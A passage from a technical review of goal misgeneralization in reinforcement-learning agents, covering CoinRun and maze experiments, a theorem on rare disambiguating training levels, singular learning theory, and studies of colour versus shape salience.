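| Route to a displaced object | Usually close to the proxy's route | Often in a different direction |
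| What the agent sees | Colour image | Grid with separate layers for walls, mouse and cheese |
| Training levels | 100,000, used repeatedly | New ones for every update |
| Longest episode | 1,000 steps | 128 steps |
| Learning rate | 0.0005 | 0.00005 |
| Weight on random behaviour | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Measure of success | How often the agent misses the coin and reaches the end | Average return |

An entropy bonus rewards the agent for varying its choices. Giving it more weight could make the mouse more likely to find displaced cheese and learn from it. But Keys and Chests used the same weight as CoinRun and still needed about 10%, so this setting is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The learning rate, which sets the size of the adjustment at each update, was ten times smaller in the gridworlds, and nobody has checked whether that matters here.

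Langosco and colleagues' own maze is a better comparison, because they trained agents on it with the same network and settings as on CoinRun. Both games used images and 100,000 levels, but the maze agent still used location as a proxy when the cheese moved around a sizable region. Shah and colleagues found CoinRun easy to correct with a different algorithm and a network with memory. These results suggest that something about the games accounts for at least part of the gap. They are not conclusive, because the maze experiment varied the region where the cheese could appear, while the 2% result came from varying how often the coin moved.

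The most obvious difference between the games is how much the agent must change its route. A CoinRun agent can collect a coin it would otherwise miss by changing a jump or two, but a mouse in a maze may need to turn away from the corner early and take a completely different path.

This difference has two opposite effects. A mouse walking to the corner from a random square passes through about 12 of the roughly 125 open squares, so it would find randomly placed cheese by accident about one time in ten, whereas an agent that ignores coins in CoinRun still collects more than half of them. Following the proxy therefore loses more reward in a disambiguating maze than in a disambiguating CoinRun level, which should make the goal easier to correct in the maze.

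But the mouse also has fewer chances to discover what it should have done. These algorithms learn by making rewarded actions more likely, and a mouse that always heads for the corner rarely gets a reward for doing anything else. If this effect is the stronger of the two, it would explain why mazes need more disambiguating levels.

None of these experiments isolates the effect of the route. Researchers have varied the length of training and the number of input layers that show the dish, but only in Cheese on a Dish. The most helpful test would be to train Langosco and colleagues' maze agent with the cheese placed anywhere in the maze in 2% of levels and in the corner in the rest, which would match the CoinRun experiment in everything but the game.

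## Why can training ignore rare disambiguating levels?

Standard reinforcement learning raises an agent's average return over all its training levels. If one level in a thousand is disambiguating, an agent can fail on every such level and lose at most a thousandth of the highest possible score. Whether it learns the intended goal depends on how close training gets to the best score and which policies the network finds first.

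### What following the proxy costs

If returns are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, an agent that pursues the proxy perfectly loses at most 1 in a disambiguating level. By definition, it loses nothing in non-disambiguating levels. Disambiguating levels make up a share α of training, so the agent's average loss is at most α.

The exact loss is α*r*, where *r* is the agent's average regret in disambiguating levels. For a mouse that always runs to the corner in Cheese in the Corner, *r* is a little over 0.8, allowing for the few unsolvable mazes and the cheese it reaches by accident. At an α of 1%, its loss from ignoring the cheese is about 0.008.

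A loss that small is easy to miss among ordinary failures. In about 18% of the ordinary mazes that Abdel Sadek and colleagues generate, walls cut the mouse off from the corner, so no policy can earn a reward. At an α of 1%, the corner-running mouse goes unrewarded in nearly 19% of its episodes, and going for the cheese would have helped in only about one in twenty of those. The loss would also be hard to see on the reward curve, since chance alone moves the average of a 256-maze batch by about 0.02.

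The loss can be even smaller when the proxy only causes delay. In Keys and Chests, a 20-step detour for spare keys lowers the value of the next chest by about 2% at the discount factor used in training. The mouse loses a lot only if it runs out of time before opening all the chests.

### Theorem 1

Abdel Sadek and colleagues formalize this arithmetic as a theorem. Training has limited computing power and rarely finds the exact optimum, so they model it as returning any policy whose average return is within a tolerance ε of the best possible. As before, *C* is the margin by which pursuing the proxy can reduce return on a disambiguating level, and β is the share of disambiguating levels after deployment.

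Theorem 1 covers the case where α ≤ ε. It states that at least one policy then has all of these properties:

- Its average training return is within ε of the best possible, so training could return it.
- It is optimal for the proxy goal in deployment.
- Its deployment return under the intended goal is more than β*C* below the best possible.

The proof constructs such a policy level by level. This is possible because it assumes that the policy can see which level it is in, so the policy's behaviour in one level doesn't constrain its behaviour in another. In each disambiguating level, the policy behaves in a way that is optimal for the proxy but loses more than *C* under the intended goal. The definition of a disambiguating level guarantees that such a behaviour exists. In every other level, the policy can follow any behaviour that is optimal for the proxy.

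It remains to check the training return. Write *V* for the policy's average return and *V*\* for the best possible, both under the intended goal. The policy is optimal in ordinary levels and earns at least 0 in disambiguating ones, so

$$V_{\text{train}} \ge (1-\alpha)\,V^*_{\text{ordinary}} = V^*_{\text{train}} - \alpha\,V^*_{\text{disambiguating}} \ge V^*_{\text{train}} - \alpha \ge V^*_{\text{train}} - \varepsilon.$$

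In deployment, the policy loses more than *C* in a share β of the levels, which gives the shortfall of more than β*C*.

The theorem shows that goal misgeneralization is possible, not that it is likely. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge this, noting that they do not model the inductive biases that determine which acceptable policy training returns. When α ≤ ε, the training score does not constrain what the agent does in disambiguating levels. A policy that always goes to the cheese is also within the tolerance, as is one that goes to the corner when the cheese is in the corner and otherwise spins on the spot, which would be a capability failure. Some other factor, such as the salience of the proxy to the network, must explain why agents so often go to the corner.

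An α above ε doesn't make the agent safe either. Pursuing the proxy lowers the average return by α*r*, which can stay within ε when *r* is small, even if α is well above ε. Only a perfect optimizer, with ε at 0, would have to achieve the best possible return in every level that can come up in training, however rare, because any shortfall would lower its average. The same paper proves a much stronger guarantee for agents trained against the levels where their regret is highest.

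### An example with numbers

Suppose that 1% of training mazes are disambiguating (α = 0.01), that training stops once the average return is within 0.02 of the best possible (ε = 0.02), and that every maze after deployment is disambiguating (β = 1). Suppose also that the best possible return averages 0.9 in both kinds of maze, and that a mouse waiting in the corner gets nothing when the cheese is elsewhere.

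| Policy | Average return in training | Average return in deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the shortest path to the cheese | 0.900 | 0.900 |
| Runs to the corner and stays there | 0.891 | 0 |
| Goes to the cheese but wanders, losing 0.015 per maze | 0.885 | 0.885 |

All three policies score within 0.02 of the best, so training could stop at any of them. The mouse that runs to the corner even scores higher in training than the mouse that wanders, although only the wandering mouse has the right goal. A designer who trained both and kept the one with the higher score would end up with a mouse that earns no reward in deployment.

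As α rises, the share of disambiguating mazes in which a mouse can miss the cheese and stay within the tolerance falls gradually. Running to the corner every time lowers the score by 0.9α, which exceeds the tolerance of 0.02 once α passes about 2.2%. Above that, a mouse can still follow the proxy some of the time. At an α of 5%, it can miss the cheese in up to 44% of the disambiguating mazes and stay within 0.02 of the best score, and at 10% it can miss it in up to 22%. This is one possible explanation for why the trained agents' blind spots covered fewer squares as α rose.

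The theorem is hard to apply because designers don't choose ε and nobody has measured it for these agents. It also can't be one fixed number for PPO. Agents kept the proxy in Cheese in the Corner at an α that was more than enough for a large improvement in CoinRun, even though following the proxy loses less reward per disambiguating level in CoinRun.

### Rare, but not few

Each episode lasts at most 128 steps, so 200 million training steps contain at least 1.56 million episodes. Even if α, the share of disambiguating episodes, is small, the agent sees many of them.

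| α | Disambiguating episodes in 200 million steps (at least) | In 1,500 million steps (at least) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 156,000 | 1,170,000 |
| 1% | 15,600 | 117,000 |
| 0.1% | 1,560 | 11,700 |
| 0.01% | 156 | 1,170 |
| 0.001% | 16 | 117 |

The true numbers are higher, because an episode ends early when the mouse reaches its goal. Each update still gives the agent few disambiguating mazes to learn from. A batch of 256 mazes contains two or three when α is 1%. At 0.1%, one appears about every four updates, and at 0.001%, about every 390.

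If only the absolute number of disambiguating levels matters, longer training could make up for a low α. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this in Cheese on a Dish, the game where domain randomization had done best. They extended training from 200 million to 1.5 billion steps and tested the agents every 100 million steps, with three training runs per setting.

At an α of 0.1%, the agents gradually stopped misgeneralizing when trained past 200 million steps. At lower values, extra training helped less and less, and even after 1,500 million steps those agents had not matched what most of the adversarial methods achieved in 200 million. The researchers consider this consistent with Theorem 1, since longer training should reduce ε by bringing the agent closer to the best score.

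The result leaves open whether the share or the number of disambiguating episodes matters more. By the end of the longest runs, agents trained at 0.01% had played at least 1,170 such episodes. That is fewer than the roughly 1,560 that the 0.1% agents had played by 200 million steps, when they had only begun to improve. So the 0.01% agents may have failed because they had not yet seen enough examples. A fair test would run them for about ten billion more steps, until their count matched that of the 0.1% agents at the end of training. The published results for this game could be explained mainly by the number of disambiguating episodes. The number needed differs between games, since more than 15,000 were not enough in Cheese in the Corner.

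### Why a proxy can be hard to dislodge

There are also reasons to expect ordinary levels to interfere with what the agent learns from disambiguating ones, so that the same number of disambiguating episodes has less effect when they are mixed with more ordinary ones.

One explanation comes from supervised learning. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) describes a small network that learned to sort points in a plane into two classes. When the horizontal position alone was enough to separate the classes, the network ignored the vertical position. After a slight shift in the points, the horizontal position was no longer enough, and the network used both. A network learns from its errors, so once one feature gives the right answer for an example, the network learns little from that example about any other feature.

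Something similar could happen to the mouse. Once it reliably reaches the corner, ordinary mazes teach it little about cheese, and nearly all of the remaining training signal has to come from the disambiguating ones. The parallel is loose because the mouse learns from rewards for its own actions, not from labelled examples.

Brown and Young found a related effect in maze agents. They trained each agent to reach one kind of object for 3 million steps, then trained many of the agents to reach another kind for 3 million more. In the second stage, the agents still valued what they had learned to value in the first, even when it was no longer part of the goal. If the two objects shared a feature, such as being red, the agents came to value the second object's new feature much less than they would have without the overlap. A goal that still partly worked made the agents learn less of a better one.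 A mouse whose corner-seeking still works in 99% of mazes is in a similar position, although Brown and Young changed the goal outright between stages rather than mixing rare exceptions into a single stage.

### Simple policies come first

Elliott and colleagues explain more generally why a proxy can last. They extend singular learning theory to reinforcement learning. This theory, developed by Sumio Watanabe, describes mathematically how Bayesian learning works in models such as neural networks, where many different parameter settings produce the same behaviour. They predict that training moves from simple policies with high regret to complex policies with low regret, often in sudden steps.

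"Simple" has a technical meaning here. Take a parameter setting at a local minimum of regret, and consider all the nearby settings whose regret is higher by no more than a small amount *c*. Together they fill some volume *V*(*c*) of the space of possible parameters, and this volume shrinks as *c* does. As *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) summarizes it, the shrinkage follows a power law,

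$$V(c) \sim c^{\lambda},$$

and the exponent λ is the *local learning coefficient*, or LLC. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, introduced it as a measure of complexity for neural networks. If λ is 1, making *c* ten times smaller makes the volume ten times smaller. If λ is 3, the volume becomes a thousand times smaller. A low LLC therefore means that many nearby settings work almost equally well, so the network can implement the policy without tuning its parameters precisely. A high LLC means that the policy needs fine tuning.

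Elliott and colleagues then consider an idealized learner that spreads its belief over all parameter settings and updates it after each episode. After *n* episodes, the belief concentrates in the region with the lowest *free energy*, which is approximately

$$F = nG + \lambda \ln n,$$

where *G* is the regret in that region. Regret counts in proportion to *n*, while complexity counts only in proportion to its logarithm. With little data, a simple policy can win despite its regret. With enough data, the policy with lower regret always wins.

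For a simple policy 1 and a complex policy 2 with less regret, the switch comes at a critical number of episodes *n*\*, given by

$$\frac{n^*}{\ln n^*} = \frac{\lambda_2 - \lambda_1}{G_1 - G_2}.$$

If policy 1 follows the proxy perfectly and policy 2 follows the intended goal, the difference in regret is α*r*, the regret from following the proxy. Making α ten times smaller makes the right-hand side ten times larger, so the proxy stage lasts a little more than ten times as long. For example, with a complexity gap of 200 and an *r* of 0.6, the switch comes after about 35,000 episodes when α is 10% and about 430,000 when it is 1%. The number of disambiguating episodes before the switch rises only from about 3,500 to 4,300. On this account, the switch depends much more on the number of disambiguating episodes than on their share, and rarity delays it mainly because those episodes accumulate slowly.

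### The gridworld test

To test whether real training behaves this way, Elliott and colleagues used the version of Cheese in the Corner without inner walls, in which agents learned to head for the corner before the cheese. This version has only 14,520 states, so they could calculate each agent's regret exactly. The LLC is much harder to calculate, so they estimated it by repeatedly nudging a network's parameters at random while pulling them back towards their trained values, and measuring how much the regret rose.

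The experiment consisted of 25 training runs of 5 billion steps each. The cheese was placed at random in 60% of episodes, and the discount factor was 0.98.

| Stage | Behaviour | Mean LLC estimate | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moves up or left at random | 28 | 6 |
| 2 | Heads for the corner, through the cheese if it is on the way | 126 | 47 |
| 3 | Goes straight to the cheese | 329 | 85 |

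The LLC estimates rose rapidly at each transition, just as regret fell. A statistical test on the 23 runs that passed through all three stages ruled out a linear relationship between the two, so the estimates were not just another measure of regret. During the last stage, the LLC drifted downwards while the behaviour hardly changed, which suggests that the network's implementation of the same policy was becoming simpler.

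The order of the stages fits the theory well, but the timing does not. The complexity gap between the second and third stages is about 200. An agent in the second stage misses randomly placed cheese about 71% of the time, which makes *r* about 0.6 after discounting. With α at 0.6, the formula predicts a switch at around 4,700 episodes. Each training update in this experiment used 9,600 parallel copies of the game, and in the illustrated run the agent was still in the second stage after 2,000 updates, or at least 19 million episodes.

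Part of the reason may be that the idealized learner can use every episode to reassess every policy, whereas a real agent learns only from what it happens to do. With the plain REINFORCE used in this experiment, an episode in which the mouse misses the cheese leaves the policy unchanged. Elliott and colleagues acknowledge that the link between their idealized learner and real training is an open problem, and use the theory only for qualitative predictions. Their experiments also kept α between 0.4 and 0.7, so the account is untested at the low values where goal misgeneralization is most common.

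Across settings, agents took longer to get from the first stage to the second when there was more disambiguating data (higher α). This makes sense if the second stage still mostly involves going to the corner, which earns less reward when the cheese is often elsewhere. The transition also took longer with a higher discount factor, because an agent that discounts delayed reward less loses less by wandering. In some settings with a high α and a discount factor of 0.99, agents went straight from the first stage to the third.

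### When does the proxy stage end?

If this account is broadly right, a flat reward curve is poor evidence that training has finished. Elliott and colleagues contrast this account with the common assumption that more training gradually refines a rough early policy into the final one. The sudden drops in regret were visible in their experiment because most episodes had randomly placed cheese. At an α of 0.1%, the returns from pursuing the proxy and the intended goal would differ by less than a thousandth of the maximum return, and a designer could easily stop training during the plateau without knowing there was anything left to learn.

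Training for longer helps only if following the proxy increases regret. When α is 0, a policy that follows the proxy perfectly has no more regret than one that follows the intended goal, so *n*\* is infinite. If the proxy policy is also simpler, the idealized learner favors it however many episodes it trains on.

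## Do more training levels help if the proxy still matches the goal?

Neither longer training nor more levels can correct a goal if none of the levels penalizes the proxy. If a generator always puts the cheese in the corner, α stays at 0 no matter how many mazes a designer draws from it.

More levels break some links between the proxy and the goal that arose by chance. In a set of five mazes, the passage along the top wall might happen to be open every time, so a mouse could do well by following that wall without learning to navigate. With more mazes, the passage would probably be blocked in at least one. But adding levels cannot break a link that the generator builds into every level. The designer has to change what the generator produces so that the proxy and the goal no longer always match, which is called decorrelation.

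A proxy can be decorrelated from the goal without more data. In *Network Randomization*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2019) trained an image classifier on photographs of bright dogs and dark cats, then tested it on dark dogs and bright cats. It got 40% right, worse than guessing. They then trained it on the same photographs passed through a randomly changing filter that scrambled their colours and brightness. Accuracy on the test photographs rose to 84%. The training set had no new animals, but the filter had made brightness a much less reliable guide to the answer.

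The same filter would not stop a CoinRun agent from learning to go right, because it changes how the level looks but not where the coin is.

### How success rose with the number of levels

In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Karl Cobbe and four co-authors measured how training on more levels affects an agent's skill. They trained eight CoinRun agents on fixed sets of 100 to 16,000 levels and a ninth on an unlimited supply. Every agent trained for 256 million steps. The team then tested the agents on new levels without further training, and repeated the experiment five times with different training sets.

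These are the average results for the better of the two networks they tried:

| Training levels | Success on training levels | Success on new levels |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.4% | 66.6% |
| 500 | 99.2% | 80.3% |
| 1,000 | 97.7% | 84.8% |
| 2,000 | 97.8% | 90.9% |
| 4,000 | 97.7% | 95.9% |
| 16,000 | 98.0% | 97.8% |
| Unlimited | 98.1% | 98.3% |

The agent trained on 100 levels solved nearly all of them but only two-thirds of new levels, so much of what it had learned applied only to the levels it trained on. With 16,000 training levels, the agent did almost as well on new levels as on its training levels. How many levels an agent needs depends on the game. In a maze game from the same paper, agents trained on 16,000 levels solved only 87% of new mazes, and they needed 64,000 levels to reach 98%.

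The coin was at the far right in both the training and test levels, so 98% success is compatible with either goal. The researchers were studying overfitting, and their experiment was a good test of whether agents could get through unfamiliar levels, but it didn't test what the agents were trying to reach.

### Huge level sets with the reward in one place

Later agents trained on more than enough levels to become skilled but still learned the proxy. Armstrong and colleagues trained an agent on 100,000 levels, about six times as many as it took to nearly close the gap in the earlier experiment, and the agent still ran past the coin.

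Shah and colleagues trained an agent on a pool of about 100 million levels, and it also ignored the coin, although it may have played far fewer levels than that. They note that larger training sets often help with robustness problems, but in their own CoinRun experiment, the fix was moving the coin.

Even the endless supply of new mazes that Abdel Sadek and colleagues generated did not help while the cheese was always in the corner.

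Each of these results shows that a large supply of levels does not guarantee the intended goal, but they do not show that the number of levels has no influence on which goal an agent learns. Testing that would require training otherwise identical agents on small and large sets of levels, with the coin always at the end, and then comparing them on levels where the coin has moved. More levels might have an indirect effect. For example, backgrounds and obstacles vary from level to level while the coin looks the same, so a large set might make the coin easier to pick out, although running right would still earn full reward.

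### Why extra levels can make the problem easier to see

An agent has to be fairly competent before anyone can tell that it has the wrong goal. The agent trained on 100 CoinRun levels failed on a third of new levels even with the coin in its usual place. If it missed a coin that had been moved, it might have been heading for the end of the level, or it might have been heading for the coin and fallen into lava.

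This also affects the measurements, because Langosco and colleagues do not count a death as goal misgeneralization. Suppose an agent ignores the coin and misses it in 40% of the levels it finishes. If it finishes 67% of new levels, its measured misgeneralization rate is about 27%. If training on more levels raises the share it finishes to 98%, the rate becomes 39%. The agent's goal is the same in both cases, but a designer who looked only at this rate would think the extra levels had made it worse.

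Extra skill can also make a wrong goal more harmful. In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) consider an agent that plans with two learned models, one that predicts the results of its actions and one that estimates their reward. If the reward model is biased, improving the predictive model makes the agent better at planning towards the wrong goal. They conclude that measures that usually improve generalization may be ineffective or even harmful in such cases.

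Adding mazes that always have the cheese in the corner could be a measure of this kind, since it improves only the mouse's navigation. The experiments show that skilled agents can pursue a proxy, but they give little evidence of how much damage that could do elsewhere, because the only harm in these games is some lost reward.

### Four combinations

The number of levels and the link between proxy and goal can vary separately, which gives four cases:

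| Training levels | Proxy and goal in training | Expected behaviour in new levels | Tested? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few | Always agree | Often fails; where it copes, probably follows the proxy | Skill only |
| Many | Always agree | Competent, but may follow the proxy | Yes, in CoinRun and mazes |
| Few | Often disagree | Often fails, having memorized its own levels | Skill only, in a related game |
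| Many | Often disagree | Competently pursues the intended goal | Yes, in CoinRun and mazes |

CoinRun-Platforms, a related game also from *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, has larger levels with several coins scattered at random across platforms, so the agent can't collect them all just by going to the end. It gets 1 point for each coin and 9 more for collecting them all. Agents trained on 100 levels averaged 14.0 points on those levels but 2.2 on new ones. Those trained on 409,600 levels averaged about 15.2 on both training and new levels.

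Scattering the coins therefore helped little when an agent trained on only 100 levels. The agent could score well by learning each level's layout, which was almost useless on other levels. Even the high scores from the largest training sets do not prove that the agents were seeking coins, because an agent that explored every platform would collect them anyway.

The result in the last row of the table also depends on how often the proxy and the goal disagree. The share of levels with disagreement that brought a large improvement in CoinRun was too small in two of the three gridworlds.

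### Memorizing the exceptions

When the proxy fails only occasionally, the size of the training set also matters because larger sets contain more disambiguating levels on average. A set of *N* levels contains an average of α*N*, and the chance that it contains none is (1 − α)^*N*. With 100 levels and an α of 1%, the average is one disambiguating level, and the chance of getting none is 37%. At 2%, a set of 100 levels has about two, while the set of 100,000 that Langosco and colleagues used had about 2,000.

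An agent can deal with one or two exceptions by memorizing them. In the level-count experiment, the agent with an unlimited supply of levels played about 2 million of them in its 256 million steps. At the same pace, an agent with only 100 levels would play each of them about 20,000 times. If one of those levels had a displaced coin, the agent would lose 1% of its possible reward by running past it every time.

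The agent could recover that reward by learning to go to the coin wherever it is, or by learning to recognize that one level and take a special route through it. Both would raise its training score by the same amount, but the special route wouldn't help in a new level. With 2,000 displaced coins, the agent would need 2,000 special routes, and a single rule about coins would probably be easier to learn. So the improvement from randomizing 2% of 100,000 levels might not carry over to randomizing 2% of 100 levels.

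Nobody has tested this directly, but there is good evidence that agents can memorize levels. The agent trained on 100 levels did slightly better on its training levels than the agent trained on unlimited levels did on its own, but much worse on new levels. Lee and colleagues trained agents on a single CoinRun level until they succeeded every time. When they changed only the style of the background, success fell to 35%. The level still required the same moves, so what the agents had learned must have depended partly on how it looked. Large image classifiers can also memorize the few training examples that contradict a misleading feature.

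Memorization does not explain every failure. Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained mice on a constant supply of new mazes, so the mice had no fixed set of exceptions to memorize, but at an α of 1% they still went to the corner.

A designer could find out whether an agent has memorized the exceptions or ignored them by scoring it separately on the disambiguating levels it trained on and on new ones. An agent that has memorized the exceptions will do well on the training levels and badly on the new ones, and the designer should then add different disambiguating levels, since repeating the old ones would only reinforce the special routes. An agent that has ignored the exceptions will do badly on both, and repeating the old levels more often might be enough.

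### Varying both kinds of diversity

None of these experiments varied both the number of levels and the disambiguating fraction. Langosco and colleagues kept the number of levels fixed, and the level-count experiment kept the coin at the end. CoinRun-Platforms scattered the coins in every level, but its rules differ from CoinRun's and its levels are larger, so comparing the two directly is unreliable.

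An experiment that varies both the number and the share of disambiguating levels could help settle which matters more. For instance, one agent could train on 1,000 levels and another on 100,000, with the coin displaced in 200 levels of each set (20% and 0.2%). The two agents should be about equally likely to go for the coin if the number matters, but the agent with the smaller set should do so more often if the share matters.

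The agent trained on fewer levels would also be less skilled, which would confuse the comparison on new levels. To reduce this problem, researchers could also test each agent on its own training levels with the coins moved. Each agent would already know how to survive most of the terrain, so a missed coin would be less likely to mean that it had died on the way. But an agent that had memorized its routes would still run past the coin, so researchers would still need the test on new levels.

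Such an experiment would need a manageable amount of compute. Testing four set sizes and four disambiguating fractions, with three training runs for each combination, would take 48 runs. At the 30 GPU-hours per run that Langosco and colleagues needed, that would be 1,440 GPU-hours, not far above the 1,200 that Abdel Sadek and colleagues used for their main experiments.

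## Why do some proxies need more disambiguating data than others?

Domain randomization corrected the goal at an α of about 1% in Cheese on a Dish but needed about 10% in Cheese in the Corner. The two games use the same grid size, algorithm and amount of training. The reward lost by following the proxy doesn't explain the gap either, because a mouse that ignores displaced cheese loses most of its reward in both games.

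Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn proxies that are easier to learn than the intended goal. A proxy might be easier because the network picks up its features readily (salience), because it takes less to specify (simplicity), or because it gives the agent more frequent feedback (density). Salience is the only one of the three that researchers have varied separately from the others.

### One dish, six copies

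The mouse in Cheese on a Dish receives the maze as a stack of grids of zeros and ones, called channels. One channel marks the walls, one the mouse and one the cheese. The dish has six identical channels. The copies add no information, but without them the goals of reaching the cheese and reaching the dish would be symmetric, since each is a single randomly placed object. Abdel Sadek and colleagues added the copies to bias the network towards the dish and produce a clearer case of goal misgeneralization.

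Copies have this effect because of how networks learn. The first layer of a network multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. If *D* channels all contain the same value *x*, together they contribute

$$(w_1 + w_2 + \dots + w_D)\,x,$$

so only the sum of the weights matters. A training step that would raise a single weight by δ raises all *D* of them by δ, and their sum by *D*δ. With six channels, the first layer's response to the dish initially grows about six times as fast as its response to the cheese, even when both objects are on the same square and predict the reward equally well.

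Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained agents with different numbers of dish channels across the usual range of α. With one channel, domain randomization was somewhat robust to goal misgeneralization even at small α. Extra channels made it significantly more susceptible, so agents needed a higher α to learn the intended goal. The 1% figure for this game comes from the six-channel version and would probably be lower without the extra channels.

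This is the most direct evidence that salience affects how much disambiguating data an agent needs, because the mazes, the rewards and the penalty for following the proxy all stayed the same. However, the one-channel result may overstate robustness at small α, because a mouse with no preference between cheese and dish would reach the cheese first about half the time, even if no training level had separated them.

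Salience of this kind also can't explain why Cheese in the Corner needed ten times as much disambiguating data. No channel marks the corner, yet the corner proxy was harder to train away than the dish proxy.

### Yellow gems and red lines

Most proxies don't have a known number of copies. To find out which features a network favours, researchers can train it on data where two features always occur together, then test it with the features separated. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line placed randomly in a maze. They then tested it in mazes with a red diagonal line and a yellow gem, so it had to choose between the original shape and the original colour.

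The agent chose the yellow gem 89% of the time in 102 trials, not counting those where the red line blocked its way. Whether this is goal misgeneralization depends on what the designer wanted. If the designer wanted the agent to seek lines, it had learned a colour proxy, and none of the training levels could have corrected it because colour and shape never varied separately in them.

There are reasons to doubt the result as evidence that colour is more salient than shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found that the agent often could not see the line. The game shrinks each image from 512 by 512 pixels to 64 by 64 before the network receives it. In a sample of 100 levels, this made the line vanish about half the time and the gem about 20% of the time.

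If the two objects vanish independently, an agent with no colour preference that goes to whichever object it can see, and otherwise picks at random, would reach the gem first in about 65% of levels. The observed 89% is well above that, but visibility probably explains some of the apparent preference for yellow.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek built a simpler maze, five squares wide, with pure colours and no dead ends. Training took about 40 minutes of GPU time instead of 40 hours, which let them train more than 1,000 agents. The first 100 learned to reach a yellow line and differed only in their random seeds. A competent agent stepped on an object it was not seeking about 20% of the time, so they counted choosing an object 80% of the time as a full preference.

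Most of these agents also strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line. But many of the same agents chose the line when it was green instead of red. A simple preference for colour over shape would not produce this switch, since neither line is yellow.

The explanation lies in how the network receives colour. An image arrives as three channels, for red, green and blue, and pure yellow is an equal mixture of red and green. An agent can find a yellow line through either of those channels and ignore the other. On a black background, its choice of channel determines which test objects it can see:

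| Channel the agent relies on | Red line and yellow gem | Green line and yellow gem |
|---|---|---|
| Red | Sees both | Sees only the gem |
| Green | Sees only the gem | Sees both |

An agent that sees both objects has reason to choose the line, because it looks the same in that channel as the line in training, but an agent that sees only the gem will go to the gem. An agent can therefore appear to prefer colour even if it has learned nothing about yellow.

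The first 100 agents trained on textured backgrounds, which were not evenly balanced between the three channels. Ramanauskas and Şimşek think this is why the red and green lines gave such different results. When they trained 100 new agents on black backgrounds, the results of the two tests were much more similar.

The channel account is incomplete. If it were complete, an agent's choice between a red and a green line should predict its choice between a red line and a yellow gem very well, but the first choice explained only 56% of the variation in the second. Another 100 agents were trained to reach a red line on a black background, where only the red channel was useful. In that channel a yellow line looks exactly like the training object, so all of the agents should have preferred a yellow line to a red gem. About half went for the gem, and the researchers could not explain why.

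Chance also plays a large part. Agents whose training differed only in the random seed ended up with different preferences. Of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. A measured threshold for α may therefore be an average over agents that learned different proxies, some easier to correct than others.

### When shape outweighed colour

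Brown and Young found that shape usually mattered more than colour. They trained twelve agents in 8-by-8 mazes, each to reach an object with a different combination of colour (black, red or blue) and shape (cross, diamond, plus or ring). They then retrained a copy of each agent on each of the eight red or black objects, which gave 96 more agents and 108 in total.

For testing, they added green and two new shapes, making 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. Each agent played 100 episodes with each pair.

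Whether an agent favored color or shape depended on the particular color and shape. An agent trained on red crosses strongly preferred crosses to red objects, while one trained on red diamonds strongly preferred red objects and had only a weak preference for diamonds. The cross was the most salient feature and black was the least. The maze walls were also black, which may have made black less useful for identifying an object.

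The three studies differ in several ways that could affect salience:

| | Langosco and colleagues | Ramanauskas and Şimşek | Brown and Young |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width of maze | 3 to 25 squares | 5 squares | 8 squares |
| Image the network receives | 64 × 64 pixels | 64 × 64 pixels | 128 × 128 pixels |
| Width of one square | 2 or 3 pixels in the largest mazes | About 13 pixels | 16 pixels |
| Training object | Yellow line | Mostly a yellow or white line | Twelve combinations of colour and shape |
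| What agents preferred | Colour, 89% of the time | Varied with colour channel and seed | Usually shape |

These results are compatible, because networks need not prefer the same feature in every setting. An object two or three pixels wide hardly has a shape to recognize, whereas a cross 16 pixels wide is easy to tell from a ring. The networks also had different designs, and Brown and Young note that earlier work found a bias towards shape in image-processing networks like theirs. Nobody has changed these conditions one at a time, so it is unclear which matters most.

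All of this concerns what agents learn when α is zero. A strongly favoured proxy probably also takes more disambiguating data to correct, but only the dish experiment has tested that. The gem-and-line maze would make a good second test. Researchers could put a red line and a yellow gem in a small share of training levels, reward only the line, and see whether the share needed changes with the size of the objects.

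### Goals learned first

Salience only partly determines an agent's preferences. Brown and Young built a model called *latent policy gradients* to explain why goals learned in a first stage of training persisted and hindered later ones. The model predicts an agent's preferences from its training history alone.

The model gives every object a value,

$$V = \phi \cdot S w,$$

where φ lists the object's features, *w* is a set of ten numbers representing what the agent has learned so far, and *S* is a fixed table describing how salient each feature is and how much learning about one affects another. When there is one object in the maze, the model predicts that the agent will reach it with probability *e*^*V* / (1 + *e*^*V*). With two objects, the higher-valued one is the likelier choice.

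To simulate a stage of training, the model adjusts *w* in small steps that make reaching the goal *g* more likely. An added term keeps the probability from getting too close to 1, so learning stops when the goal's value reaches a fixed level, 1/τ. By then, the value of any other object *x* has changed by

$$\Delta V(x) = \left(\frac{1}{\tau} - V(g)\right)\frac{k(x,g)}{k(g,g)},$$

where *V*(*g*) is the goal's value at the start of the stage and *k* measures how similar two objects are according to *S*. The first factor is how far the goal's value still has to rise. If an agent already values a new goal because of a feature it has met before, this factor is small and the agent learns little about the goal's other features.

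This table gives an example based on the similarities that Brown and Young fitted to their data. Learning stops at a level of 1, and all values start from zero, which slightly simplifies the fitted model.

| Training | Value of red | Value of the cross shape |
|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Blue diamond, then red cross | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.75 | 0.25 |

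All three agents value a red cross equally, so they would look the same in training, but the third values it mainly because it is red. Real agents showed the same pattern.

The researchers fitted a model with one set of 57 parameters to 298 agents, 190 of which were trained with a second, unrewarded object in the maze. Excluding near-ties, the model correctly predicted which of two objects an agent would prefer in about 88% of cases. It also made useful predictions about two-stage training when fitted only to agents trained in one stage.

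A version of the model that ignored everything before the last stage did much worse than the full model. A version that included both stages but ignored their order did almost as well as the full model, so order accounts for a fairly small part of the overall variation. Order mattered mainly when the two goals shared a feature.

### When should disambiguating levels arrive?

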